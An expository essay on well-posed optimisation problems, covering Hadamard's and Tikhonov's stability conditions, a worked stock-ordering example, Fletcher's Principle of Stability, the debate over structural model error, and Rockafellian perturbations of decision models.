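# Well-posed optimisation problems: when optimal decisions depend continuously on a model's inputs

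## What a well-posed optimisation problem is

Solving an optimisation problem means choosing the permitted decision with the lowest loss. The problem is well-posed when it has a solution and small changes in its data change that solution only a little. The data are the inputs the modeller supplies, such as prices, capacity limits, forecasts and probabilities. These numbers are measurements or estimates, so they are usually slightly wrong, and in an ill-posed problem a small error can lead to a very different decision.

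The term "well-posed" comes from mathematical physics. Jacques Hadamard introduced it at the start of the twentieth century for differential equations, which describe heat, waves and gravity. In 1966 Andrey Tikhonov adapted the idea to minimisation problems. The monograph *Well-posed optimization problems* (Dontchev and Zolezzi, 1993) covers both lines of work. Hadamard and Tikhonov meant different things by stability, and both meanings matter to anyone who acts on a model's output.

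### The parts of the problem

Let x stand for the decision and θ (theta) for the input, which may be a single number or a whole bundle of them. The loss from decision x under input θ is f(x, θ). The feasible set C(θ) contains the decisions that the constraints allow; it depends on θ because a budget or a capacity limit is an input too. The problem is then

minimise f(x, θ) over all x in C(θ).

A firm that wants the highest profit fits the same form, with loss equal to minus the profit.

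Solving the problem produces an optimal value v(θ), which is the lowest attainable loss, and an optimiser S(θ), which is the set of feasible decisions that attain it. S(θ) is a set because ties are common. For example, if two suppliers quote the same price, buying from either is optimal, and so is any split between them.

The set S can also be empty. Suppose the loss is 1/x and x may be any number from 1 upwards. The loss gets arbitrarily close to 0 as x grows but never reaches it, so v (strictly, the greatest lower bound of the losses) is 0 and S has no members. Papalia (2010), in *On well-posedness in vector optimization*, recalls Weierstrass's classical theorem, which guarantees that a minimum exists if the feasible set is closed and bounded and the loss is lower semicontinuous, meaning that the loss at a point never exceeds any value the loss approaches as decisions get closer to that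 point.

Few people need the exact optimum. A near-optimal decision, for a stated tolerance ε, is a feasible x with f(x, θ) ≤ v(θ) + ε. Regret applies the same comparison to a mistaken input. If the modeller assumed θ̂ when the truth was θ, and chose x̂ from S(θ̂), then

regret = f(x̂, θ) − v(θ).

Both terms use the true input. The modeller's predicted loss, v(θ̂), does not appear, so it can be far from the actual loss even when the regret is zero. If the regret is at most ε, the loss from x̂ is within ε of the minimum for the true problem. If x̂ violates a constraint of the true problem, the formula does not apply until someone assigns a loss to the violation.

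### A shop orders stock

A shop orders x units of a product before it knows the demand. Demand will be 200 with probability p and 100 otherwise. Each unit left over or short costs 1. The input is p, and the loss is the expected cost.

Orders below 100 or above 200 are easy to discard, since moving back towards that range saves 1 per unit whatever the demand turns out to be. For x between 100 and 200, the shop is 200 − x units short with probability p and has x − 100 units left over with probability 1 − p, so

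f(x, p) = p(200 − x) + (1 − p)(x − 100) = 100p + (1 − 2p)(x − 100).

The cost is a straight line in x with slope 1 − 2p. When p is below 0.5 the slope is positive, each extra unit adds to the expected cost, and the shop should order 100 at a cost of 100p. When p is above 0.5 the slope is negative and the shop should order 200 at a cost of 100(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the line is flat and every order from 100 to 200 costs 50. Hence

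v(p) = 100 · min(p, 1 − p).

As p goes from 0 to 1, the value v rises linearly from 0 to 50 at p = 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0. It has a corner at the peak but no jump, and changing p by 0.01 never changes v by more than 1. The best order, however, jumps from 100 for every p below 0.5 to 200 for every p above it. A forecaster who revises p from 0.499 to 0.501 therefore doubles the order, while the expected cost stays at 49.9.

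### Hadamard's conditions

In the form now standard, a problem is well-posed in Hadamard's sense when

- a solution exists (existence);
- there is only one (uniqueness);
- it depends continuously on the data (continuity).

*Notes on unique continuation properties for Partial Differential Equations* (2023) defines an equation A(x) = b, with data b and unknown x, as well-posed if every b has exactly one solution x and that solution depends continuously on b. Continuity means that one can keep the change in x as small as one likes by keeping the change in b small enough.

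The list of conditions took decades to settle. Park (2026), in *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory*, recounts that Hadamard already suspected in 1901 that the long-run stability of the solar system might be an ill-posed question, because an error in the initial data, however small, could overturn the answer. His 1902 definition required only existence and uniqueness, as both *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) and Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, point out. He called a well-posed problem "parfaitement bien posé", which he glossed as "possible et déterminé", meaning that it has a solution and only one. Fletcher adds that mathematicians saw only later that existence and uniqueness do not guarantee continuity.

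Hadamard was moving towards requiring continuity by 1911, when he lectured at Columbia University. *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (Hadamard, 1915) still defines a "correctly set" problem by analogy with algebra, where a system with as many equations as unknowns normally has a solution, and only one if the system is linear. But in the same lecture he dismissed as meaningless in applications calculations whose results are "utterly changed by an infinitesimal error in starting".

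His best-known example, which he presented in Zurich in 1917 and printed in his Yale lectures of 1923, concerns Laplace's equation,

∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0,

which governs steady temperatures and electric potentials. Here x and y are positions. Suppose that along the line x = 0 the unknown u is zero and its slope in the x direction is sin(ny)/n, for some whole number n. The solution is

u = sin(ny) · sinh(nx) / n²,

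where sinh, the hyperbolic sine, grows exponentially. With n = 10 the slope along the line never exceeds 0.1, and at a distance of 1 from the line u reaches about 110. With n = 20 the slope never exceeds 0.05, and u reaches more than 600,000. If the data were exactly zero, the solution would be zero everywhere. Data that come ever closer to zero therefore produce solutions that move ever further from it.

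Even then, Hadamard insisted on continuity but did not make it part of the definition. Richard Courant and David Hilbert added it in their textbook on mathematical physics. In his last book, published the year after his death, Hadamard wrote that they had been right to add the condition, and he adopted their version. The passage appears in *Жак Адамар*, a biography by Maz'ya and Shaposhnikova (Мазья and Шапошникова, 2008).

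Мазья and Шапошникова defend continuity as a separate requirement, even though existence and uniqueness sometimes guarantee part of it. For a wide class of linear equations, a theorem of Stefan Banach shows that if every b has exactly one solution, the solution depends continuously on b. But they point out that the coefficients of the equation and the shape of the region are also data, and a solution may change sharply when the boundary of the region moves slightly. The same applies to decision models, where a modeller can get a probability or a constraint wrong as easily as a target. The shop's problem has a solution for every p, and a unique one for every p except 0.5, where the order jumps.

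### Tikhonov's version for minimisation

Hadamard's continuity condition compares problems with different data, whereas Tikhonov kept the data fixed and compared decisions within one problem. His definition uses minimising sequences, which are sequences of feasible decisions x₁, x₂, x₃, … whose losses approach the optimal value. Many numerical methods produce such sequences. In Papalia's version of the definition, a problem is Tikhonov well-posed if it has exactly one optimiser and every minimising sequence converges to it.

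A unique optimiser does not guarantee that a problem is well-posed, as an example slightly adapted from Papalia shows. Let the loss be x when x is positive, and |x + 1| when x is zero or negative. Only x = −1 has a loss of zero. But the decisions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have losses 1, 1/2, 1/3, which also approach zero, while the decisions themselves approach x = 0, where the loss is 1. A solver that stops once the loss reaches 0.001 could return x = 0.001, which is about one unit from the optimiser. Tikhonov's condition rules this out. For a lower semicontinuous loss, it is equivalent to requiring that the near-optimal decisions close in on a single point as the tolerance ε goes to zero.

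The shop's problem at p = 0.49 is Tikhonov well-posed. The best order is 100, at a cost of 49, and each further unit up to 200 adds 0.02. Because this slope is positive, minimising sequences converge to 100, but the slope is very shallow. Every order from 99 to 150 is near-optimal with a tolerance of 1, and every order from 98 to 200 with a tolerance of 2. At p = 0.51, where the best order is 200, the orders within a tolerance of 2 run from 100 to 202. The two ranges almost coincide, although the two optimisers are 100 units apart. A modeller who reports the range along with the best order gives the shop a much better idea of how far it can depart from that order at little extra cost.

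At p = 0.5 the problem fails Tikhonov's definition because it has many optimisers. For such cases, Massimo Furi and Alfonso Vignoli relaxed the definition to require only that an optimiser exists and that every minimising sequence has a subsequence converging to an optimiser. The shop's problem meets this relaxed definition at p = 0.5, because orders whose cost approaches 50 must approach the range from 100 to 200.

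Tullio Zolezzi's extended well-posedness, from 1996, combines Tikhonov's idea with Hadamard's by letting the input vary as well. In Papalia's version, which keeps the feasible set fixed, a problem is well-posed at θ if it has an optimiser, its value stays finite near θ, and, whenever inputs θₙ approach θ and decisions xₙ have excess losses f(xₙ, θₙ) − v(θₙ) that go to zero, some subsequence of the xₙ converges to a member of S(θ). The shop's problem also satisfies this definition, even at p = 0.5. The best order is 100 as p approaches 0.5 from below and 200 as it approaches from above, and both orders are optimal at p = 0.5.

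### When the optimiser is a set

Zolezzi's definition allows the jump that an ordinary definition of continuity rules out. The two definitions differ in what counts as a small change in a set. Mathematicians split continuity for sets into two conditions.

S is upper hemicontinuous at θ if every open set that contains all of S(θ) also contains all of S(θ′) whenever θ′ is close enough to θ. This means that a small enough change in θ adds no members far from those already in S(θ).

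S is lower hemicontinuous at θ if, for every open set U that contains a member of S(θ), U also contains a member of S(θ′) for all θ′ close enough to θ. This means that each member of S(θ) has a member of S(θ′) near it when θ′ is close enough to θ.

If we plot the shop's optimal orders against p, the graph is a flat line at 100 until p = 0.5, a vertical line from 100 to 200 at p = 0.5, and a flat line at 200 after that. If p falls slightly from 0.5, only 100 remains optimal, and if it rises slightly, only 200 does. Both orders were already optimal at 0.5, so upper hemicontinuity holds. Lower hemicontinuity fails because an order of 150, which was optimal at 0.5, is now 50 units from the nearest optimal order. At p = 0.49, both properties hold, because the best order stays at 100 as long as p changes by less than 0.01. A real forecaster's error may well be larger than that.

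A quantity that Papalia calls the excess measures each of the two halves. The excess of a set A over a set B is the greatest distance from any point of A to B. For p just below 0.5, the only optimal order is 100, which also belongs to S(0.5), so the excess of S(p) over S(0.5) is 0. The excess of S(0.5) over S(p) is 100, the distance from an order of 200 to an order of 100.

Software usually returns only one of the optimal orders. If it breaks the tie at p = 0.5 by picking 100, the graph loses its vertical segment and becomes that of an ordinary function with a jump at 0.5, where both halves of continuity fail. A user who sees only this output cannot tell whether the jump separates two equally good orders or a good one from a bad one.

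### Value, optimiser and regret

Suppose the shop believes that p = 0.51 when the truth is 0.49, so it orders 200. With probability 0.51 demand is low and 100 units remain unsold, so the true expected cost is 51. An order of 100 would have had an expected cost of 49. The error of 0.02 in the probability therefore moved the order by 100 units and raised the shop's expected cost by 2. This increase is the regret.

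For an error of any size, if the assumed and true probabilities fall on the same side of 0.5, the shop orders the right amount and the regret is zero. If they fall on opposite sides, the regret is 100 · |1 − 2p|, where p is the true probability. This is 200 times the distance from p to 0.5, and therefore at most 200 times the error, so the regret goes to zero as the error does. The order jumps only where the shop is close to indifferent between 100 and 200. A large error can still cause a large regret. For example, a shop that assumes 0.51 when the true probability is 0.1 has a regret of 80.

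Value, optimiser and regret are three outputs of a model, and continuity of one does not imply continuity of another. Which one matters depends on the user. A finance department setting aside money for the expected cost relies on the value, a warehouse finding room for the stock relies on the optimiser, and an owner who cares about the eventual cost should look at the regret.

In the shop's problem, the optimal value is continuous, the optimal order jumps, and the regret is small, but other combinations are possible. Suppose a firm owes a fixed fee of 30 once its town's population passes a threshold, whatever the firm does. The fee doesn't change the firm's best decision or add to its regret, but the optimal value jumps by 30 at the threshold. Or suppose a taxpayer must use one of two forms, depending on whether income exceeds a limit, and the right form costs nothing while the wrong one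 costs 100. The optimal value is zero at every income, so it is continuous, but near the limit an estimate that is off by a penny can put income on the wrong side, which leads to the wrong form and a regret of 100.

A small error in the inputs can cause large regret even when the value and the optimiser are both continuous. A town builds a flood wall at a cost of 1 per centimetre and suffers damage of 1,000 if the water rises above it. If the water will reach θ centimetres, with θ below 1,000, the best wall is exactly θ centimetres high and costs θ, so the optimal decision and the value both change continuously with θ. But if the town builds for 300 centimetres and the water reaches 301, it pays 1,300 instead of 301. Its regret is 999, because the loss jumps by 1,000 when the wall is even slightly lower than the water.

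## Why a model's recommendation should survive small errors in the model

Continuity matters because modellers never know their inputs exactly, but draw conclusions as if they did. The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) asked when we can learn anything about the world from such conclusions. Philosophers know him mainly for his view that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* entry explains. His book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) also has a chapter on approximation, a neglected text that Fletcher has brought back to attention.

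If a thermometer accurate to 0.2°C reads 10°C, the reading fits temperatures of 9.99°C and 10.01°C as well as it fits exactly 10°C. Duhem called the reading a practical fact and each exact temperature a theoretical fact. Equations require theoretical facts, so the physicist has to consider a bundle of them as inputs and the bundle of results they produce. If all the results amount to the same practical fact, the calculation has produced a prediction; otherwise it is useless to the physicist, however rigorous the mathematics. Duhem therefore considered a deduction useful only if its conclusion stays approximately true when its premises are only approximately true.

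The shop's model passes this test for the expected cost but fails it for the best order, which jumps when the probability of high demand crosses 0.5. If a forecast puts that probability at "about 0.5", the shop can estimate its expected cost but can't tell which order is best.

A better forecast might settle the order, but Duhem thought that some deductions are unusable however accurate the data are. His example, from a paper Hadamard published in 1898, was a particle sliding without friction on a surface shaped rather like a bull's head, with the horns and ears stretching to infinity. Some paths stay in a bounded region for ever and others run off to infinity. However precisely one measures the start of a path that stays, the measurement also fits starts from which the particle escapes. Duhem concluded that physics could never use the mathematical answer to whether the particle stays, and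 he suspected the same of whether the planets will stay near the sun for ever. The difficulty arises because these questions cover unlimited time. Over any fixed period, the path stays close to the calculated one if the error at the start is small enough.

### The Principle of Stability

Fletcher generalises Duhem's criterion into his Principle of Stability, under which one may infer from a model that the world has some property only if all sufficiently similar models have that property too. Fletcher calls such a property stable. It need only hold throughout some neighbourhood of the model, which may be very small. Stability is necessary for the inference but not sufficient, since a model can be so far from the truth that even its stable properties are false of the world.

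He derives the principle from three premises.

- **Justification.** A model that represents a situation adequately supports only the conclusions that hold in it. If several models represent the situation equally well, they support only the conclusions they share.
- **Similarity.** Models are similar to the extent that the situations they represent are similar.
- **Imprecision.** If a modeller can justifiably infer that a situation has some property, then sufficiently similar situations have it as well.

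Suppose engineers can justifiably infer from a model that a bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry. By Imprecision, a bridge with slightly weaker steel or a slightly longer span would carry it too. By Similarity, the models of those bridges are close to the engineers' own. The engineers cannot tell these models apart by measurement, so any of them could represent the real bridge equally well. By Justification, the engineers may conclude only what all of these models imply, so each model must imply that the bridge will carry the lorry, as the principle requires.

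Fletcher regards Justification and Similarity as commitments people make when they use a model to represent the world and reason about similarity. Imprecision is closer to an empirical hypothesis, which explains why measurement and representation always involve some error. The argument depends mostly on Imprecision, which already says that justified conclusions hold in nearby situations, so anyone who doubts the principle will probably doubt Imprecision too. The appeal to models that fit equally well is more persuasive. If the engineers cannot tell two models apart, and only one of them implies that the bridge will hold, they have no grounds for believing that one.

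The word "all" makes the principle strict, because a single exceptional model in every neighbourhood is enough to block an inference. Fletcher suggests that one might allow exceptions whose total probability is zero, and that whether to allow more may depend on how much risk the user will accept. Most professional decision-makers would allow more, since an insurer, for example, does not need a conclusion to hold in every case it cannot rule out.

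### Two objections

Fletcher argues that Imprecision holds even for quantities that seem to involve no imprecision, such as the number of kits in a rabbit's litter. In Fletcher's example, untreated rabbits have litters averaging 6 kits and rabbits given a fertility treatment have litters averaging 10. Fletcher's reason is that what counts as similar depends on what the investigator can distinguish. If the investigator can tell every count from every other, each count is similar only to itself, and Imprecision holds trivially.

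The reply works, but when nothing else is treated as similar, every property is stable and the principle no longer rules anything out. This does no harm if the population count is certain, but clerks mistype numbers and census-takers miss people. A town whose fee depends on its population should therefore treat neighbouring counts as possible, even though populations are whole numbers.

The other objection comes from inverse problems, in which scientists work back from effects to causes. For example, geophysicists infer the density of the Earth's interior from the seismic waves of earthquakes. Many densities fit the same data, and arbitrarily small changes in the data can produce arbitrarily large changes in the inferred density. Similar phenomena therefore seem to lead to very different models, contrary to Similarity.

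Fletcher answers that geophysicists do not draw conclusions directly from such solutions. They first change the problem by regularising it, which steers the calculation away from wildly varying densities and makes the answer unique and stable. This seems right as an account of what scientists do, and it saves the premise. But the stability now comes from an assumption about which densities are plausible. If the real density changed abruptly at some depth, the regularised answer could be stable and still miss the change.

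### The stability dogma

Early researchers on dynamical systems, which are models of how a state changes over time, went further and rejected models with unstable properties. In 1937 Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin defined what is now called structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every system with a sufficiently similar rule of change has the same qualitative pattern of behaviour, such as the same kinds of resting points. Andronov, Pontryagin and others then treated models without this property as suspect, a policy later called the "stability dogma".

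In their 1983 textbook, John Guckenheimer and Philip Holmes wrote that "the logic which supports the stability dogma is faulty". Fletcher reads them as objecting that the dogma confuses what we can infer with what is possible. They proposed instead that a system's physically relevant properties are those that survive perturbation, so we can keep using an unstable model but must limit what we conclude from it. For example, a frictionless pendulum swings forever, but the slightest friction would eventually bring it to rest, so the model is not structurally stable. It still gives a good estimate of how long the next swing will take, because a little friction hardly changes that.

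According to Fletcher, most specialists now agree with Guckenheimer and Holmes, although some still defend the dogma. The case against it is at least as strong for decision models. Someone who followed the dogma would reject the shop's model at p = 0.5 because the set of best orders changes abruptly there, and would thereby lose a reliable estimate of the cost.

### Exactly optimal or nearly optimal

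A model's recommendation is usually a claim that some decision is optimal. Taken literally, this claim is often unstable even when the problem is well-posed. Suppose a chemical process works best at a temperature of θ degrees, and running it at x degrees causes a loss of (x − θ)². The optimiser is x = θ, which is unique and changes continuously with θ. An engineer who estimates θ at 80 sets the temperature to 80. But 80 is exactly optimal only if θ is exactly 80, so any error in the estimate, however small, makes the claim false. By the Principle of Stability, the engineer may not infer that 80 is optimal. Fletcher similarly notes that if a model has close neighbours, the claim that it is exactly the right one is unstable, so nobody can ever justifiably infer it.

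The engineer can make the weaker claim that a setting of 80 is nearly optimal. Its regret is (80 − θ)², so its loss is within 1 of the lowest possible for every θ from 79 to 81, and within 0.01 for every θ from 79.9 to 80.1. For any positive tolerance, the claim survives small enough errors in the estimate of θ, though a smaller tolerance requires a better estimate.

A model's recommendation stays close to optimal under small input errors whenever the optimal value and the loss from the recommended decision both change continuously with the input. The regret, which is the difference between them, is then continuous too, and since it is zero at the assumed input, it stays below any positive ε for inputs close enough. This condition fails for the town that builds its flood wall exactly 300 centimetres high. If the water is even slightly higher, the regret jumps to almost 1,000, so the claim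 that this wall is within 11 of optimal is unstable. The same claim about a wall of 310 centimetres is stable, because its regret is 310 − θ, which is at most 11 for any water level θ from 299 to 310. The model therefore gives better grounds for building the higher wall, even though its loss in the model is 10 higher.

An exactly optimal decision sometimes stays optimal when the model's inputs change slightly. An order of 100 is the shop's best at p = 0.49 and at every other p up to 0.5. An order of 150 is also exactly optimal at p = 0.5, but only there. It costs 50 whatever p is, so its regret is 100 · |p − 0.5|, and it is within 1 of optimal for p from 0.49 to 0.51.

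A user should therefore decide whether the choice must be optimal or only near-optimal. The shop and the engineer bear the loss from a suboptimal choice, so near-optimality is enough for them. A public body that must by law give a contract to the bidder with the lowest lifetime cost needs to know which bid is optimal. If the model's cost estimates for two bids are 10.00 and 10.01 million, and either could be off by half a million, they give no good reason to name one the winner. They do support the claim that choosing either bidder would cost at most about a million more than choosing the other.

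### When the equations are wrong

The errors discussed so far are in a model's numbers. Its equations can also be wrong, because they leave out a process or give a relationship the wrong shape. Philosophers of science call this structural model error, and they disagree about how much damage a small one does.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its ability to produce probabilities fit for making decisions. They dispute the assumption that a model close to the truth gives forecasts close to the truth.

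They illustrate the argument with fish in a pond. Let r be the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The modeller believes that next week's population will be

4r(1 − r),

when in fact it will be

0.9 · 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 · (16/5) · r(1 − 2r² + r³).

For the same r, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.005. To allow for uncertainty about the initial population, Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting values through both formulas and compared the resulting distributions. These overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight. In a repeat of the experiment with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions, the modeller's eight-week forecast agreed with the true one in only about a quarter of cases.

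The reason is that the modeller's formula is chaotic and doubles small differences every week, on average. At that rate, an error of 0.005 in the first week grows to 0.64 by the eighth, which is most of the range from 0 to 1.

In a second experiment the modeller opens a casino that takes bets on the population four weeks ahead, when the forecasts still look good. The casino divides the range of r into 32 intervals and sets the payout on each at the reciprocal of its forecast probability, so a £1 bet on an interval with a probability of 0.1 pays £10. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each. They know no more than the casino, and each stakes a tenth of their money on intervals whose forecast probability falls in a certain band. After 2,500 rounds seven of them had at least ten times their starting money. In 2,048 further trials, in which the casino had £1 million to lose, most casinos went bust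 within a few rounds and none lasted beyond about 40.

The casino lost money partly because of how it set its odds. If the forecast gives an interval a probability of 0.001 and the true figure is 0.01, the error is only 0.009, but the casino pays out £10 on average for every £1 it takes. Frigg and colleagues found that the casino did better when it treated every probability below some floor as equal to the floor. Two gamblers still won with a floor of 0.05, but none did with a floor of 0.2. The forecasts were unchanged, so a less sensitive decision rule was enough to make them usable. In a related point, Thompson and Smith advise in *Escape from model land* that decisions are more robust when they rest on a best estimate of real-world quantities than on quantities that are "optimal" within an imperfect simulation.

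The pond is only one example and proves little about other models, so Frigg and colleagues base a more general argument on structural stability. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some dynamical systems have no structurally stable system arbitrarily close to them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should first have to show that it is structurally stable. They concede that the step from structural instability to diverging forecasts is plausible but unproven.

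### The replies

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, defend climate science, one of the threatened fields. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, summarise one of that paper's main points, which is that a weather forecast depends on today's weather, but a climate projection concerns long-run averages under, say, a given level of emissions, and is meant not to depend on the starting state. The pond example gives this some support, since the two distributions of fish looked alike again by weeks 16 and 32. Frigg and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees this for other models, and that the climate, unlike the pond, has no fixed long-run distribution to settle into.

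Nabergall and colleagues argue against the appeal to structural stability. A system is not structurally stable if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains even one system with a qualitatively different pattern. This criterion does not measure how large the resulting errors are, how fast they grow or how many nearby systems produce them. Smale's theorem does not establish how common stable systems are either, since it concerns closeness and not probability. The standard definition also does not cover the pond, because it applies only to rules that can be run backwards. The modeller's formula cannot be, since it sends both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.84.

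These objections refute the general argument. They also show how far the definition is from what a forecaster needs, a bound on the error in a particular forecast. Nabergall and colleagues are less convincing when they call the pond's error untypical. They prove that adding any bounded function to a formula keeps the one-week difference as small as one likes, provided the amount added is small enough, so some nearby formulas will diverge wildly and others will not. But a chaotic formula magnifies errors of nearly every shape, so most other errors of 0.005 would probably have grown too.

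Small errors spoil the pond's long-run forecast because its model is chaotic, but many nonlinear models are not. Suppose that a population of r this week led to 2r(1 − r) next week. The population would then settle at 0.5. A formula that differed from this one by at most 0.005 would bring the population to within about 0.005 of the same level, unless the pond began almost empty or almost full. Small errors therefore don't spoil the long-run forecasts of every nonlinear model.

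Small differences in structure sometimes matter a great deal in practice. Nabergall and colleagues themselves mention Hurricane Sandy, which struck the New York area in 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, the European weather model accurately predicted the landfall, while the American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They conclude that one has to examine the evidence case by case.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that the two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests, since both accept that structural error is a real worry in some cases. Lam defends studying structural stability because a qualitative change in a model's behaviour can matter to a decision even if nobody can quantify it. But he does not want to require structural stability of every climate model, only that the particular projection be stable enough for its purpose, which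 is close to Fletcher's principle. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that their critics' objections fail. They claim there that structural error sets limits in principle on decision-relevant forecasts from structurally unstable models, which is narrower than the 2014 claim about nonlinear models in general.

Fletcher's principle alone would not have kept the modeller at the pond from going wrong. For any fixed week, a formula close enough to the true one gives a forecast as close as one likes to the true forecast, so an approximate forecast for week eight is stable in Fletcher's sense. But if errors double every week, keeping the week-eight error to about 0.01 requires a formula accurate to roughly 0.00004 in each single week, and no ecologist knows a fish population that well. Before relying on a stable conclusion, a modeller has to find out how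 large an error it can tolerate and compare that with the error the model is likely to contain.

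## Choosing the inputs to perturb and the measure of a small change

To find out how large an error a conclusion can tolerate, a modeller first has to decide which inputs might be wrong and how to measure the size of an error. Both choices affect the result, because a model can be stable under changes in one input but not another, or under one measure of distance but not another.

### From one problem to a family of problems

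A finished model is a single problem with a fixed number for every input. Let φ(x) be its loss, with φ(x) = ∞ for any decision that the constraints forbid. To test the model, the modeller replaces one or more of the fixed numbers with a variable u. This gives a function f(u, x), and a different problem for each value of u. Royset (2021), in *Good and Bad Optimization Models*, calls f a Rockafellian, after the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, if it equals the original loss at some value ū, the anchor:

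f(ū, x) = φ(x) for every x.

Suppose the shop's forecast is p = 0.49, so that an order of x between 100 and 200 has an expected cost of φ(x) = 49 + 0.02(x − 100). If the shop doubts the forecast, it can let u be the probability of high demand:

f(u, x) = 100u + (1 − 2u)(x − 100), with anchor 0.49.

If it trusts the forecast but doubts the cost of running short, it can let u be that cost per unit:

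f(u, x) = 0.49u(200 − x) + 0.51(x − 100), with anchor 1.

Both functions equal φ at their anchors, but they reflect different concerns. *Risk-averse optimization under distributional uncertainty with Rockafellian relaxation* (2026) points out that every problem has infinitely many Rockafellians. A model is therefore stable or unstable only relative to a particular Rockafellian.

In the shop's first family, u is the probability of high demand, not the demand itself. Royset draws the same distinction. The model already accounts for the fact that nobody can know next week's demand when placing the order. The perturbation represents an error in the model's assumptions about demand.

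One of Royset's examples shows how much the choice of family matters. The problem is to minimise x² + 1 subject to (x − 2)(x − 4) + u ≤ 0, with anchor u = 1. At the anchor, only x = 3 is feasible, and the optimal value is 10. At u = 0.99, the feasible decisions run from 2.9 to 3.1 and the optimal value falls to 9.41. At u = 1.01, no decision is feasible. If the modeller instead fixes the constraint at its anchor form and perturbs the objective to ux² + 1, the only feasible decision is still 3, and its loss, 9u + 1, changes smoothly with u. A modeller who perturbed only the objective would therefore not discover that even the slightest tightening of the constraint leaves the problem without a solution.

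### The shop's inputs

Suppose the shop also has a storage limit of 250 units, which does not currently affect its best order. The table lists the shop's inputs and the effect of an error in each when the others are correct.

| Input | Assumed value | How it could be wrong | Measure of the error | Effect on the best order of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of high demand | 0.49 | The shop has few past weeks to go on, or conditions have changed | Difference in probability | Jumps to 200 above 0.50 |
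| Demand sizes | 100 and 200 | Sales records miss customers who found the shelf empty | Units of stock | Follows the lower size, unit for unit |
| Unit costs | 1 left over, 1 short | Nobody knows what a disappointed customer costs | Percentage | Jumps to 200 if the shortage cost is over 4.1% higher |
| Storage limit | 250 | Other goods take up some of the space | Units of stock | None unless the true limit is below 100 |

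The 4.1% figure comes from a general version of the shop's rule. If a unit left over costs h and a unit short costs s, each extra unit ordered between 100 and 200 changes the expected cost by (1 − p)h − ps. The shop should therefore order 100 as long as s/h is below (1 − p)/p, which is 1.041 when p = 0.49.

The likely error in an input depends on where its value came from. If the shop estimated p from 100 past weeks, the standard error is about 0.05, five times the distance from 0.49 to 0.50. Royset, Chen and Eckstrand (2022), in *Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations*, show that the error in observed frequencies shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of observations. The shop would need about 2,500 weeks of records, or 48 years, to bring the standard error down to 0.01. The shortage cost is probably even less certain, because it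 includes a guess about customers who never come back.

The measure should suit how the input is used. A difference works well for a probability near a half, but a ratio is often better for a rare event. The casino at the fish pond could lose heavily on tiny differences in probability because its average payout depended on the ratio of the probabilities. For the storage limit, the direction of the error matters, because a shop that underestimates its space may order too little, while overestimating it may bring in stock that the shop cannot store.

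Errors can also combine. Raising p to 0.496 or the shortage cost by 2% leaves the shop's best order at 100, but doing both moves it to 200. Testing one input at a time misses this. *Concepts of Stability in Discrete Optimization Involving Generalized Addition Operations* (2013) defines tolerances that have the same limitation, since they are the largest rise and the largest fall in a single cost that leave a solution optimal while the other costs stay fixed. Some inputs cannot vary independently. If the probability of high demand rises, the probability of low demand must fall by the same amount, so a test in which they add up to 1.02 covers a mistake that a careful modeller would not make.

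### How the distance affects the verdict

Royset and colleagues give an example in which whether the best decision is stable depends on what counts as a nearby forecast. A decision x between 0 and 1 has a loss of (x − 1)²/4, plus a penalty of 1 if x + ξ is above zero, where ξ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At x = 0 the expected loss is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. At any other x the penalty is certain and the loss is at least 1, so 0 is the best decision. It remains the best as long as the probability that ξ = 0 is above 0.25, so small errors in the probabilities don't change it. But if the lower value of ξ is any positive number, however small, such as 0.001 instead of 0, the penalty is certain even at x = 0. The loss there rises to 1.25, and the best decision becomes x = 1.

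This model passes the continuity test if two forecasts count as close only when they list the same outcomes with nearly the same probabilities, but it fails if forecasts with slightly different outcomes also count as close. Mathematicians call the stricter notion of closeness finer. A finer notion allows fewer perturbations, which makes continuity easier to obtain, but passing is useful only if the modeller's real errors are small in that sense. If ξ is a number of broken parts, the modeller may know that it is exactly 0. If ξ is a length measured with a ruler, the modeller can't distinguish 0 from 0.001, so passing a test that varies only the probabilities doesn't show that the model can handle measurement error.

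The size of an outcome can matter even when its probability is tiny. Breytmann, Deride and Hernández (2026), in *Stability and Dual Valuation of Contingent Claims under Rockafellian Perturbations*, study an investor who has promised future payments that depend on the market and wants a portfolio that covers them. They build three Rockafellians, which perturb the probabilities, the payments, or both. For each, they prove epi-convergence, a form of convergence under which limits of optimisers are optimisers of the limit problem. This holds even if the perturbed probabilities give weight to extreme scenarios that the original model left out, in which the price of a risky asset is multiplied by a fixed factor. But epi-convergence fails if that factor can grow as fast as the probability shrinks, because the extreme scenarios' contribution to the expected price then doesn't shrink. For example,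 a thousandfold price rise with probability 1/1,000 adds as much to the expected price as a millionfold rise with probability 1/1,000,000.

Rare, extreme demand can similarly change the shop's expected cost. If the forecast omits a week with a demand of 100,100 and a probability of 0.001, the true expected cost of ordering 100 is about 149 instead of 49, although 100 is still the best order. The shop therefore needs a credible upper limit on demand before it tests the expected cost.

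A modeller also has to choose how to compare outputs, and a stricter notion of closeness between outputs makes continuity harder to obtain. Fletcher uses this to resolve a puzzle about Hadamard's particle on the bull's-head surface. Duhem chose the calculation of the particle's path as his example of a deduction that physicists could never use, yet that problem meets all of Hadamard's conditions for being well-posed.

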